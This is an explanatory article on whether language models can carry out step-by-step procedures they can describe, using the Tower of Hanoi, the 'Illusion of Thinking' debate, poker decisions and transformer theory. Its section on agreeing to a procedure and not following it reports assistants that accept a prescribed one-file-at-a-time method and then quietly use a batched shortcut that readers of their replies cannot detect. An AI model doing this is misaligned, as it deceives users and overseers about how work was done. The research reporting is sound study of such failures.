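# Whether language models can reliably carry out the step-by-step procedures they can describe

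## How a language model runs a procedure by sampling text

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Developers fit these programs to very large collections of web pages, books and source code, and the resulting models can answer questions, translate, write software and explain procedures such as long division. A procedure is a finite list of instructions that specifies what to do at every step. Models can usually state a well-known procedure correctly. They can also try to carry it out by writing down each step as text until they reach a result, but they do this less reliably. A model may make a mistake partway through, even after stating the procedure correctly.

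The reason lies partly in how a model turns probabilities into text, and a small puzzle is enough to show it.

### The three-disk Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas presented in 1883, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The goal is to move the whole stack from the first peg to the third. The player moves one disk at a time, takes only the top disk of a peg, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle is useful for studying long runs because its rules stay the same while the number of moves grows quickly with each added disk. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

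*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-debated study of puzzle-solving by language models, numbers the pegs 0, 1 and 2 and the disks from 1 (the smallest) up. The following procedure solves the three-disk Tower of Hanoi in the fewest moves. On odd-numbered moves, disk 1 goes to the next peg in the cycle 0, 2, 1, 0. Each even-numbered move is the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

The procedure calls for no foresight. The arrangement of the disks, plus the move number, settles what comes next. This is the *state* of the run, the information that has to pass correctly from one step to the next. A *trace* is the text in which a model writes out the steps of one run. A correct trace for three disks looks like this, with the disks on each peg listed from bottom to top:

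| Move | Action | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 2 1 | – | – |
| 1 | Disk 1, peg 0 to peg 2 | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Disk 2, peg 0 to peg 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Disk 1, peg 2 to peg 1 | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| 4 | Disk 3, peg 0 to peg 2 | – | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Disk 1, peg 1 to peg 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Disk 2, peg 1 to peg 2 | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| 7 | Disk 1, peg 0 to peg 2 | – | – | 3 2 1 |

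### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models handle text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, says a vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm called byte-pair encoding selects by how often they occur. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and Barolo attributes this to the model receiving the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters. Experimenters who want to test arithmetic rather than spelling have to work around this problem, as Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) did in *Show Your Work* by putting spaces between the digits of their numbers so that each digit became its own token.

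From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁): the probability of token xₜ given all the earlier ones. Imagine that a model has written the first two lines of the trace above and has got as far as "Disk 1, peg 2 to peg" in the third. The next token ought to be "1". An invented but plausible distribution gives 0.90 to "1", 0.08 to "0" and 0.02 to "2". (A real model also leaves a sliver of probability for every other token.)

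The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model names disk 1 for the third move with probability 0.95. If it then names the correct source peg with probability 1 and the correct target peg with probability 0.90, it writes the whole move correctly with probability 0.95 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.855.

To produce text, a computer draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, has the model compute a new distribution for the longer text, and draws again. This is called *autoregressive sampling*. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares each draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1 that is divided among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Only the draw is random, since the model always computes the same distribution for the same text.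 Although the computer draws one token at a time, the chain rule guarantees that it produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model assigns to that text.

*Temperature* is a setting that reshapes the distribution before the draw. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the peg example:

| Temperature | "1" | "0" | "2" |
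|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.206 | 0.103 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Limit of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. This removes chance but does not always find the most probable text. For example, token A might have probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding would choose A and produce a text with probability 0.30, though the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding also picks a wrong token whenever the model gives that token the highest probability, so the effect of temperature on accuracy depends on what kind of mistake a model tends to make.

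Users of deployed systems often can't choose the temperature. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set a default temperature of 1.0 for programmers who use their models, and that several leading models now reject any other setting. Deployed systems also usually discard the least likely tokens before drawing one.

### What training rewards

The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that it assigns as much probability as possible to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability therefore means a continuation is typical, and that no term in the training objective refers to whether it is correct. The typical continuation is usually correct for a textbook puzzle, but this is not guaranteed for a position that few people have written about.

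Training and use also differ in the text the model continues. During this first phase, it always predicts the next token of a real document, but during generation it continues text that it has partly written itself, including any mistakes it made.

Developers train *reasoning models* further, usually by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential version. For each question, the company sampled 16 responses from the model and scored them by fixed rules, such as by comparing a final number with the known answer. It then adjusted the parameters to favour responses that scored above the average for that question. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and the layout of the response, but not on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the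 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer and included passages in which it checked earlier work and tried alternatives. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the general approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reports that it is often used.

The accuracy reward makes correct final answers more likely, and writing careful steps is one way to reach them. But a response with a faulty step and a correct final answer earns the same accuracy reward as a flawless one, so the reward does not ensure that the model follows the procedure correctly.

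### Written text as working memory

A model that has to give the final position of a long puzzle immediately must do all the work in a single pass through its network, which has a fixed number of layers. Nye and colleagues proposed letting the model first write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, their models wrote the sum of the last digits, the carry, the sum of the first digits and then the answer. They trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. The models failed completely on the longer numbers without the scratchpad, but larger models did increasingly well when they used it. For computer programs, Nye and colleagues had the model write each executed line and then the resulting values of the variables, in the same format as the Hanoi table.

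Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the broader practice in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. *Chain-of-thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wei and colleagues obtained it from existing models by showing them a few worked examples, eight in most of their arithmetic tests. They also had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which added tokens without content. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, which suggests that the benefit came from the content of the steps.

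Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, imagine a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word in each interval. The person has to write on the board whatever they will need later. A language model is in much the same position between one token and the next. Implementations do store some internal results to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute all of them from the text.

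Experiments support this picture. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) studied multi-digit multiplication and dynamic programming, a technique that builds a solution from stored partial results. Changing an intermediate value in the text changed the later results, much as overwriting a variable would in a program. Removing the words around the values did not make the results worse. The analogy has limits, however, because a model can compute a lot between one written step and the next. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without written steps, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. A strong model might work out several Hanoi moves internally and write only the last.

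How much the model has to reconstruct depends on the format of the trace. *The Illusion of Thinking* asks for only a list of moves, so the model must work out the current position unless it has noted it elsewhere in its reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) asks for a single next move and the resulting state, and *LEAD* (2026) also records the state after every move. When the state is written down, each step requires little more than reading the last line and applying the rule.

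### One wrong move

In the example distribution, "0" had a probability of 0.08 as the target of the third move. About one draw in twelve would therefore send disk 1 back to the peg it started from. The move is legal. If the model then follows the procedure without any further mistake, the trace continues like this:

| Move | Action | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wrong) | Disk 1, peg 2 to peg 0 | 3 1 | 2 | – |
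| 4 | Disk 2, peg 1 to peg 2 | 3 1 | – | 2 |
| 5 | Disk 1, peg 0 to peg 2 | 3 | – | 2 1 |
| 6 | Disk 3, peg 0 to peg 1 | – | 3 | 2 1 |
| 7 | Disk 1, peg 2 to peg 1 | – | 3 1 | 2 |

From the fourth line on, each move is the one that the procedure requires in the position above it. But after the seventh move, the disks are split between two pegs. If the procedure continues, move 15 returns the disks to their position after move 3, so the procedure repeats the same twelve positions forever and never reaches the goal.

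The wrong line is now part of the text that the next-token distribution p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is conditioned on, so every later probability depends on it. An error in recording the position has a similar effect. If the model writes the correct third move but copies the position incorrectly, the following lines may apply the rule to an arrangement that the moves never produced. The earlier, correct lines remain in the text, so a model could go back and correct the mistake, but the procedure includes no instruction to do so.

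### Four questions, and what "reliably" means

The claim that a language model "can do" the Tower of Hanoi could mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Asking a model for the procedure and reading its reply tests whether it can state the rule. A separate question is whether the model can represent the computation, meaning whether a network with that many layers and that much room to write could compute the right next step from every position that may arise. This is largely a mathematical question, and a positive answer doesn't show that training has found the right parameters.

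A sampled run is a *faithful execution* if every step is the one the stated procedure requires. Reaching the goal is a looser standard. The simulator behind *The Illusion of Thinking* checks that each move is legal and that the disks end up on the right peg, but it does not require the shortest solution. If a model made the wrong third move above, then moved disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 1 and followed the procedure from there, it would finish in eight moves. The simulator would accept that run, but it is not a faithful execution because the third move breaks the procedure.

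The written steps may not produce the answer. The three-disk solution is common in books and on websites, so a model might recall the final position from memory and write out the moves without using them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a trace may be incorrect, may misrepresent what caused the answer, and may have no effect on later computation. This matters beyond puzzles because developers monitor reasoning text for harmful behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

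Reliability also has to be defined numerically. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, or deciding what steps to take, from execution, or carrying them out, and defines measures of execution. *Task accuracy* at a given length is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point. *Horizon length* is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, 50% unless stated otherwise. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps that update the state correctly, whether or not the state was right beforehand. A run can have high step accuracy and still count as a failure for task accuracy, as the faulty run in the table does with six of its seven steps right.

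A model runs a procedure reliably if it has at least a stated probability of following it faithfully over a stated number of steps, for instance 99% over seven moves. Any claim of reliability should also specify the prompt and temperature, since both change the distribution from which the run is sampled. A figure for seven moves does not automatically apply to 1,023, because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake.

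## The difference between stating a procedure and carrying it out

The gap between stating a procedure and carrying it out is the share of a model's replies that state the procedure correctly minus the share of its runs that follow it faithfully for n steps. The size of the gap depends on n. For example, if a model always states the Tower of Hanoi procedure correctly, completes 90% of three-disk runs and never completes a ten-disk run, its gap is 10 percentage points with three disks (7 moves) and 100 points with ten disks (1,023 moves).

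How to interpret a model's failure to carry out a procedure depends on where the procedure came from. A model may write the procedure itself and then fail because it never used it. If the user supplies the procedure in the prompt, the model doesn't have to discover it, so a failure has to come from misreading the instructions, misapplying them, losing track of the state or ignoring them. A model may also agree to follow a method the user prescribes and then do something else. Every step may be well within its ability, so this kind of failure is weak evidence about its skill.

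### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, contains the best-known test of whether models can carry out a procedure they are given. It uses the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start on opposite sides of an empty square and must swap places. They can only move forward, by sliding or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the model must rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

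The main subjects were reasoning models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, DeepSeek-R1, and o3-mini from OpenAI. For each size of each puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 responses per model at temperature 1.0. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. One illegal move was enough to fail a run. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to about zero, at sizes that varied somewhat by model:

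| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing are hard to compare. The model could write about a hundred correct Hanoi moves but went wrong around the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. In River Crossing, it had only the rules and had to search for a plan, so its failures there are mostly evidence about planning. The Hanoi results are more direct evidence of whether it can carry out a procedure, since a simple rule determines every move.

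Shojaee and colleagues then removed the need to find a method by adding pseudocode for a complete solution to the Hanoi and Checker Jumping prompts. They told the models that they could use it as a scratchpad. They expected this to help, since following an algorithm should take much less work than devising one. Accuracy barely changed, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes.

This is a striking result, but the pseudocode was not easy to follow by hand. The Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries moves from left to right and backtracks when it gets stuck. This happens quickly. With two checkers of each colour, it slides two red checkers forward and then has no legal move. A model executing the algorithm still has to explore many failed attempts. The Hanoi algorithm is recursive. To move n disks, it calls itself to move n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest,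 and calls itself again to put the others on top. Anyone who executes this on paper must keep track of up to n unfinished nested calls, which a plain list of moves doesn't record. The rule in which disk 1 cycles around the pegs needs only the current position and the move number. The experiment therefore shows that a textbook program did not help models that had very probably seen it many times in training. A rule that is easier to apply one move at a time might have helped more.

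*BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, includes a worked example of a failed run. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had to solve the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without extended reasoning. According to the annotated transcript, its first 22 moves were correct. Move 23 should have moved disk 1, the smallest, as every odd-numbered move does in the shortest solution. The model instead put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It then made 40 more moves and stated that all the disks had reached the goal. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, but the run stopped at 63, which happens to be the minimum for six disks.

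### Output limits, impossible puzzles and correct code

Critics replied within days that the collapse came from the design of the test. The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Lawsen later said the paper was a joke and full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. Its main arguments can still be checked, and other critics made them independently.

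The argument that models ran out of room to write their answers explains the failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with thirteen or more disks, but not those on smaller ones. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the runs of thirteen disks or more from the revised version of their paper. But performance collapsed on much smaller puzzles, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. A model that runs out of room leaves a correct but unfinished list, whereas these models made their first wrong move at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

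Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short by choice. One replication had quoted a model as stopping "to avoid making this too long". The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan (2025) reran part of the Hanoi experiment in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* and observed something similar. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do manually, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. This probably explains why the models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became very hard, which Shojaee and colleagues considered a sign of a fundamental limit. The runs with nine or more disks are also poor evidence about careful execution, because in many of them the model did not attempt it, so the failures at seven and eight disks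 are more informative.

The River Crossing objection is correct. A solution exists only if the boat holds at least four people or if the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. The original experiment used a three-person boat for six or more pairs, which has no solution, and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now restrict the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

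To show that the models understood the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a Lua function that prints the solution for fifteen disks. In a few trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This tested whether the models could state the procedure, since a computer would carry out the 32,767 moves. The result is therefore compatible with the finding it is often cited as refuting. Shojaee and colleagues found that models could not reliably carry out the algorithm as text, even when the prompt contained much the same program.

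Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accept this but argue that the models fail at execution because the interface doesn't let them run code. In their trials, OpenAI's o4-mini without tools declared some solvable River Crossing puzzles logically impossible. When it could run Python code, it attempted a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without extended reasoning, had the same tools and submitted an invalid solution. These are only a handful of transcripts about a different puzzle, and in the successful one the model relied on the Python interpreter to check its plan. They are better evidence of what a system with tools can achieve than of how reliably a model can write out the steps itself.

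The most useful reply is a replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each configuration. To keep each answer short, it divided the Hanoi solution into stages, and each prompt asked for a fixed number of moves from where the last stage had ended. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks, so long answers were not the main problem. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

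Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's cognitive limits, but their design allows a simpler explanation. Dividing a run into stages shortens each answer but doesn't reduce the total number of moves, any of which can go wrong. A stage that starts with only the disks' positions may also leave the model without the move number. Without that number, the model can't tell directly whether disk 1 should move next, and may undo its last move.

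Their River Crossing results were very different. On solvable puzzles, the same model succeeded reliably with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and the hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat. The number of pairs matters little with a four-person boat because one actor and agent can take another pair across, return together, and fetch the next. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule about who can be together never restricts a move. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. A model from 2025 could therefore write out nearly two hundred steps without error when each step was easy and there was hardly any state to track.

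### Two separate skills, or one skill repeated

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. The model answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. Yet it could correctly explain how to compare decimals by aligning the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right. Zhang calls this gap a "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that models learn to explain and to execute procedures through separate pathways.

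Zhang's argument has three premises. The first is that a model stores each token as a list of numbers that reflects all the contexts in which the token occurred in training. Because "9.11" may be a decimal, a software version or a date, Zhang holds that the model can't treat it cleanly as a number. The second is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't compute exactly. According to Zhang, its attention layers, which bring together information from different places in the text, can find the operation and the numbers but can't create a new value. The feed-forward layers, which transform that information, can in this account only approximate exact operations by fitting patterns. The third premise is that predicting the next token gives the model no mechanism by which a learned instruction could guide its execution, so a description of long division and a worked long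 division are just two kinds of text to predict. Zhang concludes that reliable execution is impossible for such models and that making them larger won't change this.

None of the premises is strong enough to support that conclusion. Mixed representations are a plausible cause of the 9.11 error, but a model can use the surrounding text to determine which meaning applies. Part of Zhang's evidence for separate pathways comes from t-SNE, a technique that compresses high-dimensional data into a flat map, and Zhang acknowledges that such maps may miss relevant structure. The claim about feed-forward layers is strongest when a model must produce the result of a long calculation at once, whereas a Hanoi move or the sum of two digits has only a few possible outcomes. Zhang also cites a proof that writing intermediate steps increases what a transformer can compute, but sets such steps aside as a workaround.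 This excludes the case in dispute, where a model writes out a procedure step by step.

The last premise matters most here. The training objective has no separate term for obeying instructions, but a procedure in the prompt is part of the text on which every next-token probability depends, and training data contain many instructions followed by worked examples. Whether a model learns to use the instructions to predict the worked examples is an empirical question. Zhang's own example suggests that it can, since Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly when illustrating the method, though it did not use that skill when it answered directly.

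The rival explanation is that carrying out a procedure requires only the ability to apply its rule once, and that long runs fail because the model has to apply the rule so many times. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk Tower of Hanoi only about 44% of the time. On this view, supplying the algorithm doesn't help because the model already knew it, whereas Zhang's view is that instructions cannot steer execution. The supplied-algorithm experiment is therefore consistent with both explanations, but other results can distinguish them.

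The most direct test is in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which describes a version of Hanoi with ten disks labelled in random order, so that a memorised solution is useless. The prompt supplies a rule: write the move number in binary, and the position of its last 1 determines which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, but a model that couldn't use instructions should have failed even when few moves were requested. The study fits the decline with a formula for many small random errors, and concludes that the cause is accumulated error rather than a failure of reasoning. Zhang's view also fits poorly with the run of more than a million moves in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, in which language models chose every move, one at a time.

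The rival explanation also fits some of the data poorly. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its runs, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move if the rate is constant. At that rate, it would solve the nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, in 3% of runs, so no successes in about 25 runs would be unremarkable. The apparently sudden collapse may just reflect a steady error rate on a puzzle that roughly doubles in length with every disk.

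Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't fit this pattern. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the model solved a little under 80% of seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight. Even if it had solved only half of the seven-disk puzzles, a constant error rate per move would predict about 25% at eight, so something other than the number of moves must have changed. The model may have stopped working through the moves, as Chan saw it do at nine disks. Or its error rate may have risen as the run went on, a possibility that later experiments have measured directly.

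Not all the errors come from random sampling. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it failed with eight disks, one size earlier than with ordinary sampling. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero produces nearly the same text each time, so this amounts to about one observation per puzzle size. Still, at some point in that run the model gave a wrong token a higher probability than the right one. "The same skill applied many more times" is therefore a better description than two separate pathways, provided that the skill can vary with the position and the text already written.

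### People who know the rule

Many people who know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi also make mistakes when they try it with eight disks. Marcus, who regards the Apple results as a serious blow to language models, considers this the main weakness in the argument based on them. Chan is not confident of writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error, and would write a program instead. Neither offers measurements, so the comparison can't show whether people or models are more reliable. It does show that failing at eight disks is not enough to conclude that a model doesn't understand the procedure, since few would conclude that about a person.

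Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that the argument never assumed that humans have no limits. Mirzadeh put more weight on the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help. That is a fair point, but a person who already knows the rule wouldn't gain much from seeing it again either, since a printed copy doesn't prevent slips caused by inattention.

Marcus has a different reason for not excusing the models. He argues that people fail largely because their memory is limited, whereas a computer has gigabytes of it. But those gigabytes hold the model's parameters. Its working memory is the text, and a list of moves alone doesn't record the current position. A person solving a physical puzzle can see where the disks are. A fair comparison would have the person dictate all 255 moves without seeing the pegs, or have the model write down the position after each move.

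Marcus's other point, that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, is harder to answer. The comparison with humans is relevant to what a model understands, but knowing that a human might also have failed does not help someone who needs a correct result.

### Agreeing to a procedure and not following it

So far, the models have mostly tried and failed, or given up because the task was long. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studies tasks in which every step is easy. In the standard example, a user tells an AI assistant to open fifty files individually with a particular tool, without using scripts or other agents. The assistant agrees, then processes all fifty files with a single batched command. This can be seen in the log, which records every request the model sends to outside software.

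Shin defines the compliance gap as the rate at which a model agrees to follow an instruction minus the rate at which it actually follows it. Claude Sonnet 4 had the maximum gap of 100 percentage points, because it agreed to the instruction and then bypassed it ten times out of ten. In the default condition, none of the six models tested followed the prescribed method in any of 60 sessions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures may not describe current systems.

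When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. The models could therefore read files one by one, and usually did when there was no quicker way. Compliance also depended on the task. It reached 97% for keeping an audit trail but only 4% for masking personal data. Changing the temperature made no difference. These results suggest that the models had learned to prefer shortcuts in some situations. A missing skill or an accumulation of slips would not explain the results.

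Shin traces the preference to training that rewards the text of a reply regardless of what the model did. A model that reports reading fifty files earns the same reward however it read them. Rewarding correct final answers has the same weakness. Shin proves that a gap is inevitable under such training, but the proof covers only reward schemes that ignore the model's behaviour, so it doesn't apply if a developer scores the log.

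The shortcut is also hard to notice. Nine people who read the replies without the logs did not correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied, and they barely agreed with one another. Shin supports this claim with the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that no analysis of a message can extract more information about its source than the message contains. The theorem limits what a reader can learn from a reply, but it doesn't show that the reader can learn nothing. A reply that misses an error planted in the files, for instance, might well reveal the shortcut. Checking the log is still sound advice for a user who needs to know that a method was followed.

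### Misapplying a rule in a single step

A model can also state a procedure and fail to follow it within a single decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and checked their decisions against a simple rule that compares equity with pot odds. Equity is the player's estimated share of the pot, given the cards. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot would then contain. A player should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

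Wang asks separately whether a model's action matches the decision it stated and whether that decision follows from the model's own reasoning. Studies of "saying and doing" often merge these two questions. When the models had to state their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

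Wang got very different results from the same kind of output by using a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. The program reported contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, but most of these were its own errors. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and a simple search easily picks the wrong one. The reported rate of contradictions can therefore depend heavily on how researchers identify the model's stated decision.

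The reasoning that led to the decisions was less reliable. In a separate run, Haiku had to write its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines. It chose the action the rule required in 62.1% of cases. Of the errors Wang could classify, 37.8% came from a poor equity estimate and 28.8% were borderline cases. In the remaining 33.4%, the model had reasonable numbers and the correct rule but still drew the wrong conclusion. In one such case, it wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule requires a raise here because 0.42 is well above 0.217, but the model wrote "call" and described the hand as only marginally strong.

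Unlike slips in a long procedure, these mistakes occurred when the model had the rule and the numbers in front of it and needed to make only one comparison. If the model had trouble with the arithmetic, it should have erred in both directions, but 99.5% of the 218 misapplications were too cautious. Wang attributes this partly to hedging, in which general remarks about a weak hand override the calculation. To test this, Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and omit qualitative comments. The misapplication rate fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and nearly all the remaining errors were still too cautious.

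Wang also tested whether supplying a rule improves play. The table shows how often each model chose the action that Wang's reference rule required:

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no written reasoning requested | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Rule supplied, no written reasoning requested | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |
| No rule, written reasoning requested | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |

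Wang concludes that a supplied rule doesn't reliably help, which resembles the Hanoi result, but the comparison is flawed. The supplied rule was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise if the margin was above 0.05. A model that called with a strong hand would have followed the rule and still been marked wrong. The four-line test doesn't have this problem, because its prompt contained the complete rule. Haiku scored 62.1% on that test, hardly better than its 61.0% with written reasoning and no rule, so the conclusion may well be right for that model.

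The gap between stating a procedure and carrying it out is not the same in every model. DeepSeek-Reasoner took the same four-line test, and misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of its classifiable errors. Most of the others came from poor estimates of the equity. Both models learned to predict text before any further training, so a difference this large is hard to reconcile with Zhang's view that the gap follows from the architecture and the training objective alone.

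## Which procedures a model can run in principle

Zhang's claim that transformers can't execute procedures reliably is partly mathematical, and theorists have studied in detail what these networks can compute. Their results are more favourable to transformers than Zhang's conclusion is, if the network can write down enough intermediate steps.

### One pass through the network

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every position can draw on all the earlier positions in the layer below, so the network does a lot of work in parallel. But any operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so a longer input adds only parallel work.

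Theorists describe what transformers can compute in terms of circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, add and multiply, but they probably can't follow an arbitrary chain of dependent steps.

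*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit in small transformers trained from scratch. The task amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Without written steps, a two-layer network tracked about the first 8 rotations correctly, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. A network can handle several rotations per layer because it can combine neighbouring rotations in parallel and then combine the results. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved every list length tested, up to 128 rotations.

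Writing out the steps helps because the model runs another full pass for each new token, and that pass can use everything written so far. A trace of 1,000 tokens allows 1,000 passes in sequence, so with a longer trace the model can perform more operations that depend on earlier results.

The single-pass limit for tasks like this one rests on a conjecture that most theorists believe but nobody has proved, namely that TC⁰ is smaller than a slightly larger class called NC¹. A 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu doesn't need the conjecture. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains, it shows that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence if

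H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the precision in bits and n the length of the prompt. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256. Even a tiny network with H × d × p = 1,000 would need a prompt of at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens before the theorem applied. The theorem proves that a limit exists, but it gives no useful estimate of where real models reach it.

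### How much each length of trace adds

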